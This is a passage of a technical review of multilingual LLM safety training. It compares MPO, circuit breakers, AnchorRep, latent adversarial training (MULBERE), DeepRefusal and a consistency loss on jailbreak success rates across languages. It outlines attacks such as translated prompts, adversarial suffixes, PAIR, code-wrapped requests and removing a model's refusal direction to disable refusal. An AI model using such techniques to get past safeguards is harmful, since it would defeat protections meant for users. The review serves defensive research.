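The size of MPO's safety gain is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues counted every reply except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, even if it was irrelevant or garbled. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested the public MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail with a judge that counted only unsafe answers as successful attacks. The model's average ASR outside English was 3.9%, slightly higher than the 3.3% it had before MPO training. The difference between the two evaluations suggests that MPO mostly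 turned confused replies into proper refusals. That would be an improvement for users, but a smaller gain in safety than a fall from 32% to 6% implies.

The part of MPO that acts on activations did not make the model safer. Without it, average ASR was slightly lower, at 4.9%, but the model's score for general conversation fell from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10, with the largest loss in Japanese. Holding the English activations in place protected usefulness in other languages, while the text-based term taught the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that MPO gave better multilingual safety than CLA and LENS, two earlier methods that bring a model's internal representations of different languages closer together.

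## Circuit breakers tested in six languages

Unlike MPO, circuit breakers define the safety objective on activations, disrupting the internal states that lead to harmful text. Because any successful attack has to put the model into such a state, Zou and colleagues expected the method to stop attacks absent from the training data. They tested one such attack, translation, in six languages.

### How representation rerouting works

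Zou and colleagues' main method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which they generated with an uncensored language model. They dropped any example that closely resembled a prompt in HarmBench, their test set. The retain set contains text on which the model should stay the same, including ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, which already refuses most harmful requests, they also added refusals to this set.

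Llama's existing refusals also make it harder to produce the harmful states that training is meant to disrupt. The researchers therefore added examples in which the model processes a harmful answer without the request that would trigger a refusal. This lowered the average attack success rate across six English-language attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

The researchers do not state the language of the harmful examples in the paper's data appendix, but it is almost certainly English. They screened the examples for word overlap with HarmBench, which is in English, and that check would be nearly useless for text in other languages. All six test languages were therefore probably not used in this training, although the developers of the original models may have used some of them in earlier safety training.

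The loss on harmful text is the cosine similarity between the activation in a frozen copy of the model, h₀, and the one in the model being trained, h, with negative values counted as zero. Training applies it at layers 10 and 20 and combines it with a loss on retained text:

loss on retained text = ‖h − h₀‖

total loss = cₛ × (loss on harmful text) + cᵣ × (loss on retained text)

The harmful-text loss covers both the request and the answer. The two weights change during training, where t is the current step and T the total number of steps:

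cₛ = α (1 − t / 2T)

cᵣ = α t / 2T

Training starts with all the weight on disrupting harmful text and ends with the two losses weighted equally. Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for Mistral-7B, and trained each model for 150 steps of 16 examples, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. Training changes only the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's layers up to layer 20.

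Suppose a harmful answer has activation (3, 4) in the frozen copy and (5, 0) in the model being trained. The cosine between them is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. A harmless answer's activation has moved from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.4), a distance of 0.5. Halfway through Llama's training, cₛ is 7.5 and cᵣ is 2.5, so the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. If training turns the harmful activation to (4, −3), it is at right angles to the original and its loss is zero. Turning it further, to (3, −4), makes the cosine negative, but its loss stays at zero. By the last step both weights are 5, and the same shift in the harmless activation adds 2.5 to the total loss instead of 1.25.

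This training may transfer to other languages, because a harmful answer in Thai should produce middle-layer activations similar to those of its English equivalent. But adapters that respond only to harmful English would lower the loss just as well, as they would with a text loss.

### Results in six languages

Zou and colleagues used Google Translate to put English HarmBench prompts into Chinese, Italian, Ukrainian, Thai, Zulu and Guarani, an indigenous language spoken mainly in Paraguay. They translated the answers back into English, scored them with HarmBench's classifier and checked the results by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The English row comes from their separate test of untranslated prompts.

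| Language | Llama-3-8B | Llama, rerouted | Mistral-7B | Mistral, rerouted | Mistral, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Chinese | 24.8 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Italian | 26.6 | 3.7 | 50.7 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Ukrainian | 21.1 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Thai | 22.4 | 2.9 | 31.2 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| Zulu | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Guarani | 16.2 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
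| High-resource average | 25.7 | 3.5 | 50.7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Medium-resource average | 21.7 | 3.1 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Low-resource average | 10.4 | 3.9 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Average of six | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |

The six languages are Chinese and Italian (high-resource), Ukrainian and Thai (medium-resource), and Zulu and Guarani (low-resource). Mistral's rates are identical in Chinese, Italian and Ukrainian, which could be a coincidence or a reporting error.

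Rerouting cut Llama's ASR by 90% in English and by 82% on average in the six other languages, so most of the effect carried over to languages that were probably absent from the harmful training text. The relative reduction was smaller in the low-resource languages (62%) than in the high-resource ones (86%). This is only weak evidence of poorer transfer, because the rerouted model's ASR was between 2.9% and 5.0% in every language and the low-resource languages had lower rates before rerouting. The rerouted model's rates differ by multiples of about 0.4 points, which suggests roughly 240 prompts per language. The improvement in Zulu would then amount to about four answers.

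The last column is for R2D2, a Mistral model trained to withstand adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an automated search appends to a harmful prompt to make the model comply. Its average ASR in the six languages was lower than rerouted Mistral's, and about three-quarters of the difference came from Thai. This doesn't establish that text-level training transfers better, because the two models differ in other ways. Zou and colleagues describe R2D2 as having had only supervised fine-tuning, so it did not start from the same chat model as rerouted Mistral. R2D2 is also a weaker assistant. It scored 6.0 out of 10 for general conversation, compared with 7.5 for rerouted Mistral, and refused 10.6% of harmless English requests, compared with 3.4%.

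R2D2 also gave harmful answers to 16.5% of prompts in English but only 4.7% in translation. It probably wrote fewer usable answers in languages such as Thai and Guarani, or refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Better safety in these languages is a less likely explanation, because R2D2 was trained mainly in English.

Zou and colleagues did not compare rerouting with SFT or DPO in multiple languages on the same model and data. They reported refusal rates for harmless requests only in English, where rerouting raised Llama's rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. They did not try adding harmful text in other languages to the training set. When they varied the categories of harm in the training set instead, protection depended largely on how close the test category was to the training examples.

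### When inability looks like safety

The unmodified models gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, whereas Yong and colleagues had found that attacks worked better in low-resource languages. Zou and colleagues noted the disagreement and left it for future work.

The most likely explanation is that the models could not use these languages well enough to give harmful answers. Mistral complied with 57.8% of harmful prompts in English and 50.7% in Italian, but only 6.6% in Zulu. A model that refuses so rarely in English is unlikely to have learned to refuse in Zulu. The much more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the Zulu prompts in Yong and colleagues' test.

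ASR depends on both ability and willingness:

ASR = u × c

Here u is the share of harmful prompts the model could answer usefully, and c is the share of those that it does answer. Suppose Mistral could usefully answer 90% of the prompts in Italian and 10% in Zulu. Given its measured ASR, it would have complied with 56% of the prompts it could answer in Italian and 66% in Zulu. Its refusal would be weaker in Zulu, even though its ASR is almost eight times higher in Italian.

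If rerouting left u unchanged, rerouted Mistral would still comply with 37% of the prompts it could answer in Zulu (3.7 / 10), compared with 7% in Italian (6.6 / 90). That would mean rerouting transferred poorly to Zulu, even though the ASR in the table is lower there than in Italian. However, if judge errors accounted for 3 of the 3.7 points, only 7% of answerable Zulu prompts would succeed. The published figures are consistent with both cases. Testing the model on harmless questions of similar difficulty in each language would give an estimate of u.

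Other tests point to the same problem. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that English-only models generally had higher ASR in high-resource languages such as Chinese and Italian than in Bengali or Swahili, and it warns against taking their low ASR in Swahili at face value. In multilingual models, ASR was relatively high in medium-resource languages. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) distinguishes a "harmfulness curse" (weaker refusal in low-resource languages) from a "relevance curse" (less complete and less relevant answers). The first raises ASR and the second lowers it, so ASR can rise or fall as resources become scarcer.

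A slightly later Llama model did show the expected gap. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English HarmBench prompts, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Keeping only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed the rate by at most 2.4 points in any language, so poor translation of the prompts probably doesn't explain the gap. The experiment included no similar check on the classifier that judged the answers.

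The type of attack may matter as well. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages. Models were safer in high-resource languages when the harmful request was plain, but more vulnerable in those languages when the researchers wrapped it in a jailbreak. One possible reason is that an elaborate jailbreak works only if the model understands its instructions.

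The difficulty persists in larger models. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus fell into repetitive loops on most Amharic prompts. Its ASR was 9.0% in Amharic and 19.5% in Albanian, but the researchers calculated these rates only from answers they could score. Excluding the loops avoids counting a malfunction as safety, but it leaves a small and unrepresentative set of Amharic answers.

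### Back-translation and garbled answers

Translating answers into English lets researchers use an English judge, but the judge then scores the translator's text instead of the model's. The translation hides whether the model replied to a Thai prompt in Thai or in English. It may also turn broken Zulu into fluent English, making a useless answer look harmful, or lose the important details of a dangerous one. Such errors can raise or lower ASR, and they are probably more common in Zulu and Guarani than in Italian. *TukaBench* (2026) avoids translation for a sample of answers in African languages by having three native speakers label each one. It also counts deflections, where a model neither helps nor complies, separately from harmful answers.

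The format of the results matters especially for circuit breakers because, as Zou and colleagues describe, a model under attack commonly begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) attributes this to rerouting, which pushes activations outside the range that normal text produces. The switch keeps harmful content from the user, but it isn't a refusal because it doesn't tell the user that the model has declined. In a language the model writes badly, a user couldn't tell whether the meaningless text came from a safety measure or a malfunction.

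Garbled answers can also make a model look better on harmless prompts. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, retrained Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and gave it 1,320 harmless English prompts that sound dangerous. Its refusal rate fell from 66% to 17%, but 77% of its answers were gibberish. For Mistral, the share was 22%. They applied the loss to layers 18 to 30 instead of layers 10 and 20 and used different training data, so the results may not apply exactly to the original models. But the publicly released circuit-breaker version of Mistral gave 83% gibberish.

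Nobody has reported comparable figures for the six translated languages, so the 3.5% average for rerouted Llama is consistent with either mostly clear refusals or mostly nonsense.

Judges don't reliably recognise gibberish either. Wertheizer and colleagues gave several judges 100 garbled English answers. WildGuard labelled 71 of them unsafe, and two HarmBench classifiers each labelled 13 unsafe. If a quarter of rerouted Llama's translated answers were garbled, a 13% error rate would add about 3.3 points to ASR, nearly all of the model's average. The manual checks by Zou and colleagues should have caught some of these errors, but a checker who saw only the English translation would have little evidence that the original was garbled.

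One remedy is to detect the harmful state and replace the answer with a proper refusal. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations that stops the model when any token of its answer looks harmful. On five English tests, this lowered Mistral's average ASR from 80.6% to 14.3%, while rerouting lowered it to 11.2%. The attacks did not target the classifier, so it might do worse against an attacker who knew about it. Its performance on Zulu answers would depend on how well a classifier trained on English detects harm in activations from Zulu text. DeepRefusal instead trains the model itself to give a worded refusal while its activations are disturbed.

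### AnchorRep in Spanish and Chinese

Zou and colleagues suggested moving harmful activations towards a refusal direction instead of just away from their old position, but they did not test it. Wertheizer and colleagues included a loss term for this in AnchorRep, a defence against jailbreaks that an attacker develops on one model and uses on another. They reasoned that these attacks work because different models arrange harmful prompts similarly in activation space. AnchorRep therefore makes the protected model's arrangement less like that of a second, frozen model, called the anchor.

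It measures the resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of harmful prompts, each model produces a table K that shows how similar every prompt's activation is to every other's, after subtracting the average activation. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with tr denoting the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

CKA = tr( K₁K₂ ) / √( tr( K₁K₁ ) × tr( K₂K₂ ) )

If both models place a prompt about explosives near one about weapons and far from one about fraud, their tables will be similar and CKA will be close to 1. The tables are the same size even when the models' activations have different lengths, so the anchor can come from another model family.

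The full loss has five parts:

loss = γ CKA − α cos( h, r ) + β D + ε KL + δ S

Training lowers CKA and turns the activations h on harmful prompts towards a refusal direction r. D is the squared distance between the model's activations and their original values, with harmless prompts counting five times as much as harmful ones. KL measures how far the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts have drifted from the original model's. S is an SFT loss on written refusals, which the researchers use for models that refuse poorly.

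The direction r is the average activation for 15 harmful prompts followed by a refusal, minus the average for the prompts alone. The refusals come from ten English templates. Because both averages use the same harmful prompts, r should capture refusal more cleanly than the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts. Training uses just 30 harmful prompts from the English set AdvBench. In the main English test, AnchorRep lowered the attack success rate against Mistral from about 36% to 1.1% on adversarial prompts developed on 20 models.

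For the multilingual test, Wertheizer and colleagues wrote 100 harmful prompts and translated them into matching English, Spanish and Chinese sets. They classified all 1,200 answers by hand because the original models often refused Spanish or Chinese prompts in English, and the AnchorRep models refused in unusual ways that automated judges misclassified. The table gives ASR in percent before and after training.

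| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 → 0 | 12 → 2 | 5 → 2 |

Mistral's improvement in Spanish is good evidence that a defence built from English refusals and English harmful prompts can work in another language. With 100 prompts per language, the fall from 5% to 2% in Chinese could easily be chance. Llama had almost no room to improve in any of the three languages. Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource, so the test doesn't show whether the defence works in languages like Zulu or Guarani, where the models are less capable.

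Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the English refusal direction generalises across languages. Their experiment supports transfer for AnchorRep as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the direction's contribution. Mistral's loss also included SFT on written refusals, and the English-only DPO runs in the RefusEU experiments transferred to Spanish without any activation loss. The only relevant ablation, run in English, set the CKA weight to zero for Mistral. ASR on transferred attacks stayed at zero, but refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by 32 percentage points. The other terms were enough to stop the attacks, and CKA helped limit unnecessary refusals. Removing the refusal-direction term and repeating the Spanish test would show how much that term contributes to transfer.

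None of the AnchorRep models' answers in the multilingual test were garbled, a clear advantage over circuit breakers. But AnchorRep's safe answers are often not refusals either. The researchers describe "hollow compliance", in which the model appears to go along with a request but gives no usable information, for example by describing an invented mind-reading device. They counted such answers as safe and did not report how often the models explicitly refused in each language.

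They also did not run their retrained circuit-breaker models on the Spanish and Chinese prompts. Zou and colleagues' 2024 test still seems to be the only published test of circuit breakers in low-resource languages.

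## Refusal training under perturbed activations

Circuit breakers can leave a model producing nonsense because their loss on harmful text has no target sentence. Targeted latent adversarial training (T-LAT), introduced by Sheshadri and colleagues, instead teaches the model to write a refusal while an adversary disturbs its activations. Two papers tested such training outside English. In one, T-LAT on English data lowered the average attack success rate in nine languages by only about 14%. In the other, a related method called DeepRefusal lowered it by 82% to 98% in five languages, depending on the model.

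### The adversary's step and the model's step

In full, the losses for the disturbance δ and for the weights each reward one answer and penalise the other, where y⁺ is the refusal and y⁻ the harmful answer:

choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimise −log π(y⁻ | h + δ) − log( 1 − π(y⁺ | h + δ) )

choose the weights to minimise −log π(y⁺ | h + δ) − log( 1 − π(y⁻ | h + δ) ) + loss on ordinary chat

The second line is the first with the two answers swapped, plus a term that keeps the model useful, which training computes without any disturbance. An older, untargeted version has a simpler min-max objective:

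min over weights, max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss( refusal | h + δ )

The untargeted adversary only pushes the model away from refusing, while the targeted one pushes it towards a particular harmful answer. In English tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, targeted training protected much better than untargeted training against some attacks and about as well against others.

The adversary finds δ by taking small steps that each lower its loss. Whenever δ grows longer than ε, the adversary scales it back to length ε. If ε is 5 and a step leads to (6, 8), which has length 10, the adversary continues from (3, 4). Sheshadri and colleagues do this at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit at each, and perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens.

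Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05. (Real answers have many tokens and far smaller probabilities.) The loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.95, or 0.16, so ordinary refusal training would change the model little. If the adversary lowers the refusal's probability to 0.2 and raises the harmful answer's to 0.7, the loss rises to 2.81, about 18 times as much. T-LAT can therefore train the model further on English prompts it already refuses.

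The supervision is still text, because every loss term measures the probability of a written answer and none specifies what the activations should be. The defence could therefore depend on English wording, as it could with SFT.

In English, T-LAT helped mainly against jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, plain refusal training and T-LAT both reduced the attack success rate on direct requests to zero. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, the rate was 14.3% after refusal training and 3.3% after T-LAT. The T-LAT version also perturbed the vectors that enter the first layer, and it needed nine times as much computation as plain refusal training.

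Sheshadri and colleagues' only test in another language measured forgetting rather than refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books, then measured its familiarity with them in Spanish. The score fell from 0.683 to 0.038 when they trained without adversarial perturbations and to 0.012 when they trained with them, so most of the transfer to Spanish did not depend on the perturbations.

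### MULBERE in nine languages

Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, applied T-LAT to Llama-2-7B-chat in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, and held out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese. For each training language in turn, they ran T-LAT on Google translations of Sheshadri and colleagues' prompts and answers, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chat. One version used chat in the same language and another used English chat throughout.

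The test used 100 direct requests per language from HarmBench, which the team translated with SeamlessM4T, an open translation model. The team ran HarmBench's classifier on the answers 20 times, and the table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Language | Base model | English-only T-LAT | Multilingual T-LAT, multilingual chat | Multilingual T-LAT, English chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
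| English | 4.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Spanish | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Korean | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Arabic | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Swahili | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Amharic | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mandarin (held out) | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Greek (held out) | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Vietnamese (held out) | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Average of nine | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

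Dunca and colleagues report that MULBERE lowered ASR by 75% compared with the base model and by 71% compared with English-only T-LAT. If both averages cover the same tests, English-only T-LAT lowered ASR by 14% compared with the base model (0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86). This matches the table, where average ASR falls from 4.14% for the base model to 3.57% for English-only T-LAT.

The 75% and 71% match the nine-language averages for the MULBERE version with English chat, although the paper describes them as averages for both versions in the training languages. In the six training languages, the English-chat version lowered ASR by 67% compared with either alternative, and English-only T-LAT raised it by 2%. The multilingual-chat version lowered ASR by 57% compared with the base model. Dunca and colleagues suspect that poor translations made the multilingual chat data less useful, and show a Greek example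 that repeats the same word over and over.

These percentages are based on few harmful answers. Across 900 prompts, the base model gave about 37, English-only T-LAT gave 32, and the better MULBERE version gave 9. The difference between 37 and 32 could easily be chance, but the drop to 9 is too large for that. Judging the answers 20 times reduces the judge's random errors, but it doesn't make the sample of prompts larger.

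In the held-out languages, the better version lowered average ASR from 5.7% to 0.8%, a larger relative drop than in the training languages. This suggests that refusal transferred across languages, but it doesn't establish transfer to low-resource ones. Dunca and colleagues class Vietnamese as low-resource, but MultiJail classes it as high-resource. Their two clearly low-resource languages, Swahili and Amharic, were both in the training set.

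### The judge and the missing comparison

The results for Swahili and Amharic are also close to meaningless. Dunca and colleagues checked the judge on the base model's answers to harmless requests and report accuracies of 76% in English, 47% in Mandarin, 25% in Arabic and zero in both Swahili and Amharic. They do not say what counted as correct. The judge probably never classified a Swahili answer as doing what the user asked, in which case it would miss harmful answers too. If it had instead labelled every harmless Swahili answer harmful, the base model's ASR would probably have been well above 0.5%. Llama-2's limited ability in these languages may also have kept ASR low, as with circuit breakers in Zulu.

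T-LAT on English data raised ASR in English from 4.7% to 7.0%. Dunca and colleagues suggest that English-only training overfitted to English jailbreaks, which might explain worse results in Spanish or Mandarin but would not explain the increase in English. Sheshadri and colleagues, using the same judge, measured an ASR of zero on direct English requests for the same base model. Differences in prompts or judge settings, or errors by the judge, could account for much of the 4.7% baseline.

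Dunca and colleagues also did not train a model on the same translated refusals without perturbing its activations. All three of their trained models used T-LAT, and the fine-tuning between rounds used ordinary chat, not refusals. They argue that MULBERE should outperform standard fine-tuning because T-LAT already includes refusal training. But they needed the comparison for that very reason, since the refusal text alone might have produced the whole gain. The multilingual models also went through six rounds of T-LAT, compared with one for the English-only model, so the extra training may explain their gain.

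Text-based training can reduce ASR by about as much as MULBERE did. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR in held-out languages by 87%, compared with 85% for MULBERE. Most of that reduction may come from SFT, since SFT alone lowered the model's average non-English ASR on MultiJail from 3.3% to 1.2%, and DPO then lowered it to 0.9%. The models and tests differ too much to rank the methods, but MULBERE's result does not show that the perturbations helped.

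Dunca and colleagues measured usefulness with multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Arabic and Swahili. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in most cases. They did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the fall in ASR might come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

### DeepRefusal: removing the refusal direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, replaced the adversary's search with a fixed operation. Their method, DeepRefusal, finds one refusal direction r, scaled to length 1, by Arditi and colleagues' procedure. During fine-tuning, it removes that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

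h′ = h − Q M r rᵀh

Q is drawn once per layer and M once per token within that layer, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues set p = 0.5, so removal affects a given token at a given layer a quarter of the time. They apply the removal to the residual stream and to the attention and MLP outputs. The loss is the same as in SFT, so the model has to write a refusal even when part of its usual refusal signal is missing.

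Some examples also begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must refuse to continue. The training data consists of 2,000 harmful examples from Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker set, 4,000 ordinary chats and 500 examples meant to limit unnecessary refusals. Xie and colleagues added no data in the languages they tested. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

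The multilingual test used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, with 440 prompts in each of five languages, all translated from the same English requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, before and after DeepRefusal.

| Language | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24.09 → 0.45 | 20.68 → 5.23 | 53.18 → 4.09 | 24.09 → 2.05 |
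| French | 22.27 → 0.23 | 17.95 → 4.55 | 57.27 → 4.55 | 18.86 → 0.68 |
| Tamil | 20.23 → 0.45 | 4.09 → 0.23 | 8.86 → 3.18 | 16.59 → 1.14 |
| Marathi | 29.32 → 0.45 | 11.82 → 0.45 | 21.36 → 5.91 | 24.55 → 3.86 |
| Malayalam | 28.18 → 0.68 | 4.32 → 0.00 | 24.55 → 5.91 | 12.05 → 0.91 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DeepRefusal generalises across languages without extra data in those languages. The Llama-3 results are the most convincing, because the original model gave harmful answers to 20–29% of prompts in the three Indian languages and the trained model to less than 1%. As with MULBERE, though, the comparison can't show how much the disturbances contributed, because the only baselines in this test are the original models. Xie and colleagues do not name the judge or report how often the models refused harmless requests in these languages.

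They did make the necessary comparison in English, varying p on Llama-3-8B while keeping the training data the same. With no removal (p = 0), ASR on plain harmful requests was already only 0.6%, and with p = 0.5 it was zero. On CodeAttack, which hides a request inside computer code, ASR fell from 46.7% to zero. Refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 20.0% to 28.5%.

The effect on translated requests may therefore depend on whether a model processes them like plain requests or like an unfamiliar format such as code. If it processes them like plain requests, training on refusal text alone might have achieved nearly as much, as English-only DPO did in other European languages. If it processes them like code, removal could matter a lot, though that also varies by model. On CodeAttack, refusal training without removal lowered Llama-2's ASR from 49.0% to 0.4%, while Mistral's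 ASR was still 73.5% even with DeepRefusal.

Removing the refusal direction could plausibly improve refusal across languages. Wang and colleagues found that removing the English refusal direction also ends refusal in other languages, which suggests that DeepRefusal disables a shared mechanism during training. A model that has learned to refuse English prompts with this direction removed might also refuse a Tamil prompt whose score along it would normally be too low to trigger refusal. The model would have to use other information in the activations, and refusal would carry over only if Tamil prompts produced that information too.

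### Why the two results differ

DeepRefusal lowered average ASR by 98% on Llama-3 but by 82% on Llama-2, so its effect depends somewhat on the base model. Atil and colleagues likewise found that the effectiveness of simple defences depends on the model and the language. Even on Llama-2, DeepRefusal's reduction was far larger than the 14% that English-only T-LAT achieved.

Chinese is the only language in both multilingual tests. On Llama-2, English-only T-LAT raised ASR in Chinese from 5.5% to 6.9% (about one answer in 100), while DeepRefusal lowered it from 20.7% to 5.2% (68 answers in 440). The original model's ASR was almost four times as high in the second test, so the prompts or judges must have differed considerably. A test with a higher starting rate and more prompts is also much more likely to detect an improvement.

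T-LAT and DeepRefusal also perturb activations differently. T-LAT's adversary searches for a separate δ for each prompt, limits its size and does not perturb the answer's tokens. DeepRefusal removes the same direction every time, however large its contribution, in both the prompt and the answer. T-LAT's adversary may find weaknesses specific to English prompts, while DeepRefusal always attacks a direction that many languages share. Sheshadri and colleagues found that T-LAT's results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and Dunca and colleagues reused the settings chosen for English.

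Xie and colleagues compared T-LAT and DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B in English. Both methods brought ASR on plain requests to zero. On CodeAttack, ASR was 49.2% after T-LAT and 0.2% after DeepRefusal. When the researchers removed each trained model's own refusal direction, ASR was 91.0% for T-LAT and 0.2% for DeepRefusal. T-LAT apparently left refusal dependent on a single direction, though the comparison somewhat favours DeepRefusal because its training simulates this attack.

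The kind of disturbance could therefore affect transfer, but the weak MULBERE test seems more likely to explain most of the disagreement. English training appears to make English refusal worse in that test, so it is poor evidence about transfer to other languages. Training the same model on the same English data with plain refusal training, T-LAT and DeepRefusal, then testing each version on the same translated prompts, would settle the question.

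### Refusal in fewer directions

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how such training affects the refusal signal in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They used the untargeted version, perturbing activations at layer 4 of Llama-2-7B-chat, so their results may not apply fully to T-LAT. They paired 100 harmful English prompts with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the harmless prompt's activations from the harmful prompt's in each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variation in these differences each explains.

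After latent adversarial training, the first direction explained 54% of the variation and the second 20%, for a total of 74%. The shares were 49% and 5% in the original model, and a model trained with perturbed input vectors was similar, at 44% and 5%. Latent adversarial training therefore concentrated more of the variation in the first two directions, mostly by increasing the second direction's share.

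The refusal direction from the latent-trained model was also more effective for attacks. The original model refused 20.4% of harmful prompts when its own direction was removed, but only 10.8% when the latent-trained model's direction was removed instead. The latent-trained model refused 16.9% when its own direction was removed. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the latent-trained model is more vulnerable to such an attack than the original model, but the 95% confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap.

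Abbas and colleagues used only English prompts, so the effects on other languages have to be inferred. If other languages share the two strengthened directions, English-only training could make refusal more reliable in many languages, but an attacker could also disable it in all of them by removing just those two directions. Ivanova's results make this sharing plausible, since the English direction controlled refusal in every language she tested. But if the second direction reflects English wording, strengthening it would do little for refusal in Swahili.

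The wording of refusals in the training data may also affect how many directions a model uses for refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a version of OLMo-2 with about 1 billion parameters and linked concentrated refusal signals to training answers with similar openings. More varied openings spread the signal over more directions and made it harder to remove. Refusals in six languages begin with different words, so multilingual training might partly counteract the concentration that Abbas and colleagues found. This could make refusal harder to disable, but could also make it more dependent on the prompt's language.

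## Losses that align translations of the same prompt

Training with perturbed activations can improve refusal in Swahili only if the activations for Swahili prompts happen to resemble the perturbed English ones. A more direct approach is to show the model the same prompt in several languages and penalise differences between the activations. If all the translations produce nearly the same activation, refusals learned in English should apply to all of them. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* with a multilingual consistency (MLC) loss, which needs translated prompts but no refusals written in the other languages.

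### How MLC measures agreement

MLC is an addition to ordinary safety training in English:

total loss = (SFT or preference loss on English answers) + λ × (consistency loss)

The model processes each training prompt in English and in translation. For each version, MLC applies a linear map, r = Wh + b, to the final-layer activation h of the last prompt token. The map is trained together with the model's weights. MLC then divides each r by its length, and the resulting m unit vectors, one per language, form the columns of a matrix Z.

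The consistency loss depends on how close these vectors are to lying on a single line. It uses the singular values of Z, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Each measures how strongly the vectors extend in one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the squares of the singular values add up to m. If all the vectors lie on one line, σ₁ is √m and the others are zero.

consistency loss = −log( exp(σ₁ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ / τ) )

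The sum runs over all singular values, and training averages the loss over prompts. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss penalises slightly misaligned vectors. Bu and colleagues found that τ = 0.2 was a good compromise.

Suppose the only two languages are English and Swahili, and the English vector is (1, 0). The table shows the loss for three Swahili vectors, with τ = 0.2. For comparison, the last column shows a simpler loss, 1 minus the cosine similarity.

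| Swahili vector | σ₁ | σ₂ | Consistency loss | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.041 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.0008 | 0.0 |

By the second row, the consistency loss has fallen 94% from its initial value and the cosine loss only 60%. MLC therefore does much less to align translations that are already fairly similar.

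The formula treats all languages the same, so moving the English vector to the Swahili one would lower the loss as much as the reverse. English behaviour spreads to Swahili, rather than the other way round, because the other part of the total loss keeps rewarding safe answers in English. The formula also gives the same low value if the Swahili vector points the opposite way, to (−1, 0). This probably doesn't happen in practice, since Bu and colleagues found high positive similarity between all ten languages after training.

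### Safety in the ten training languages

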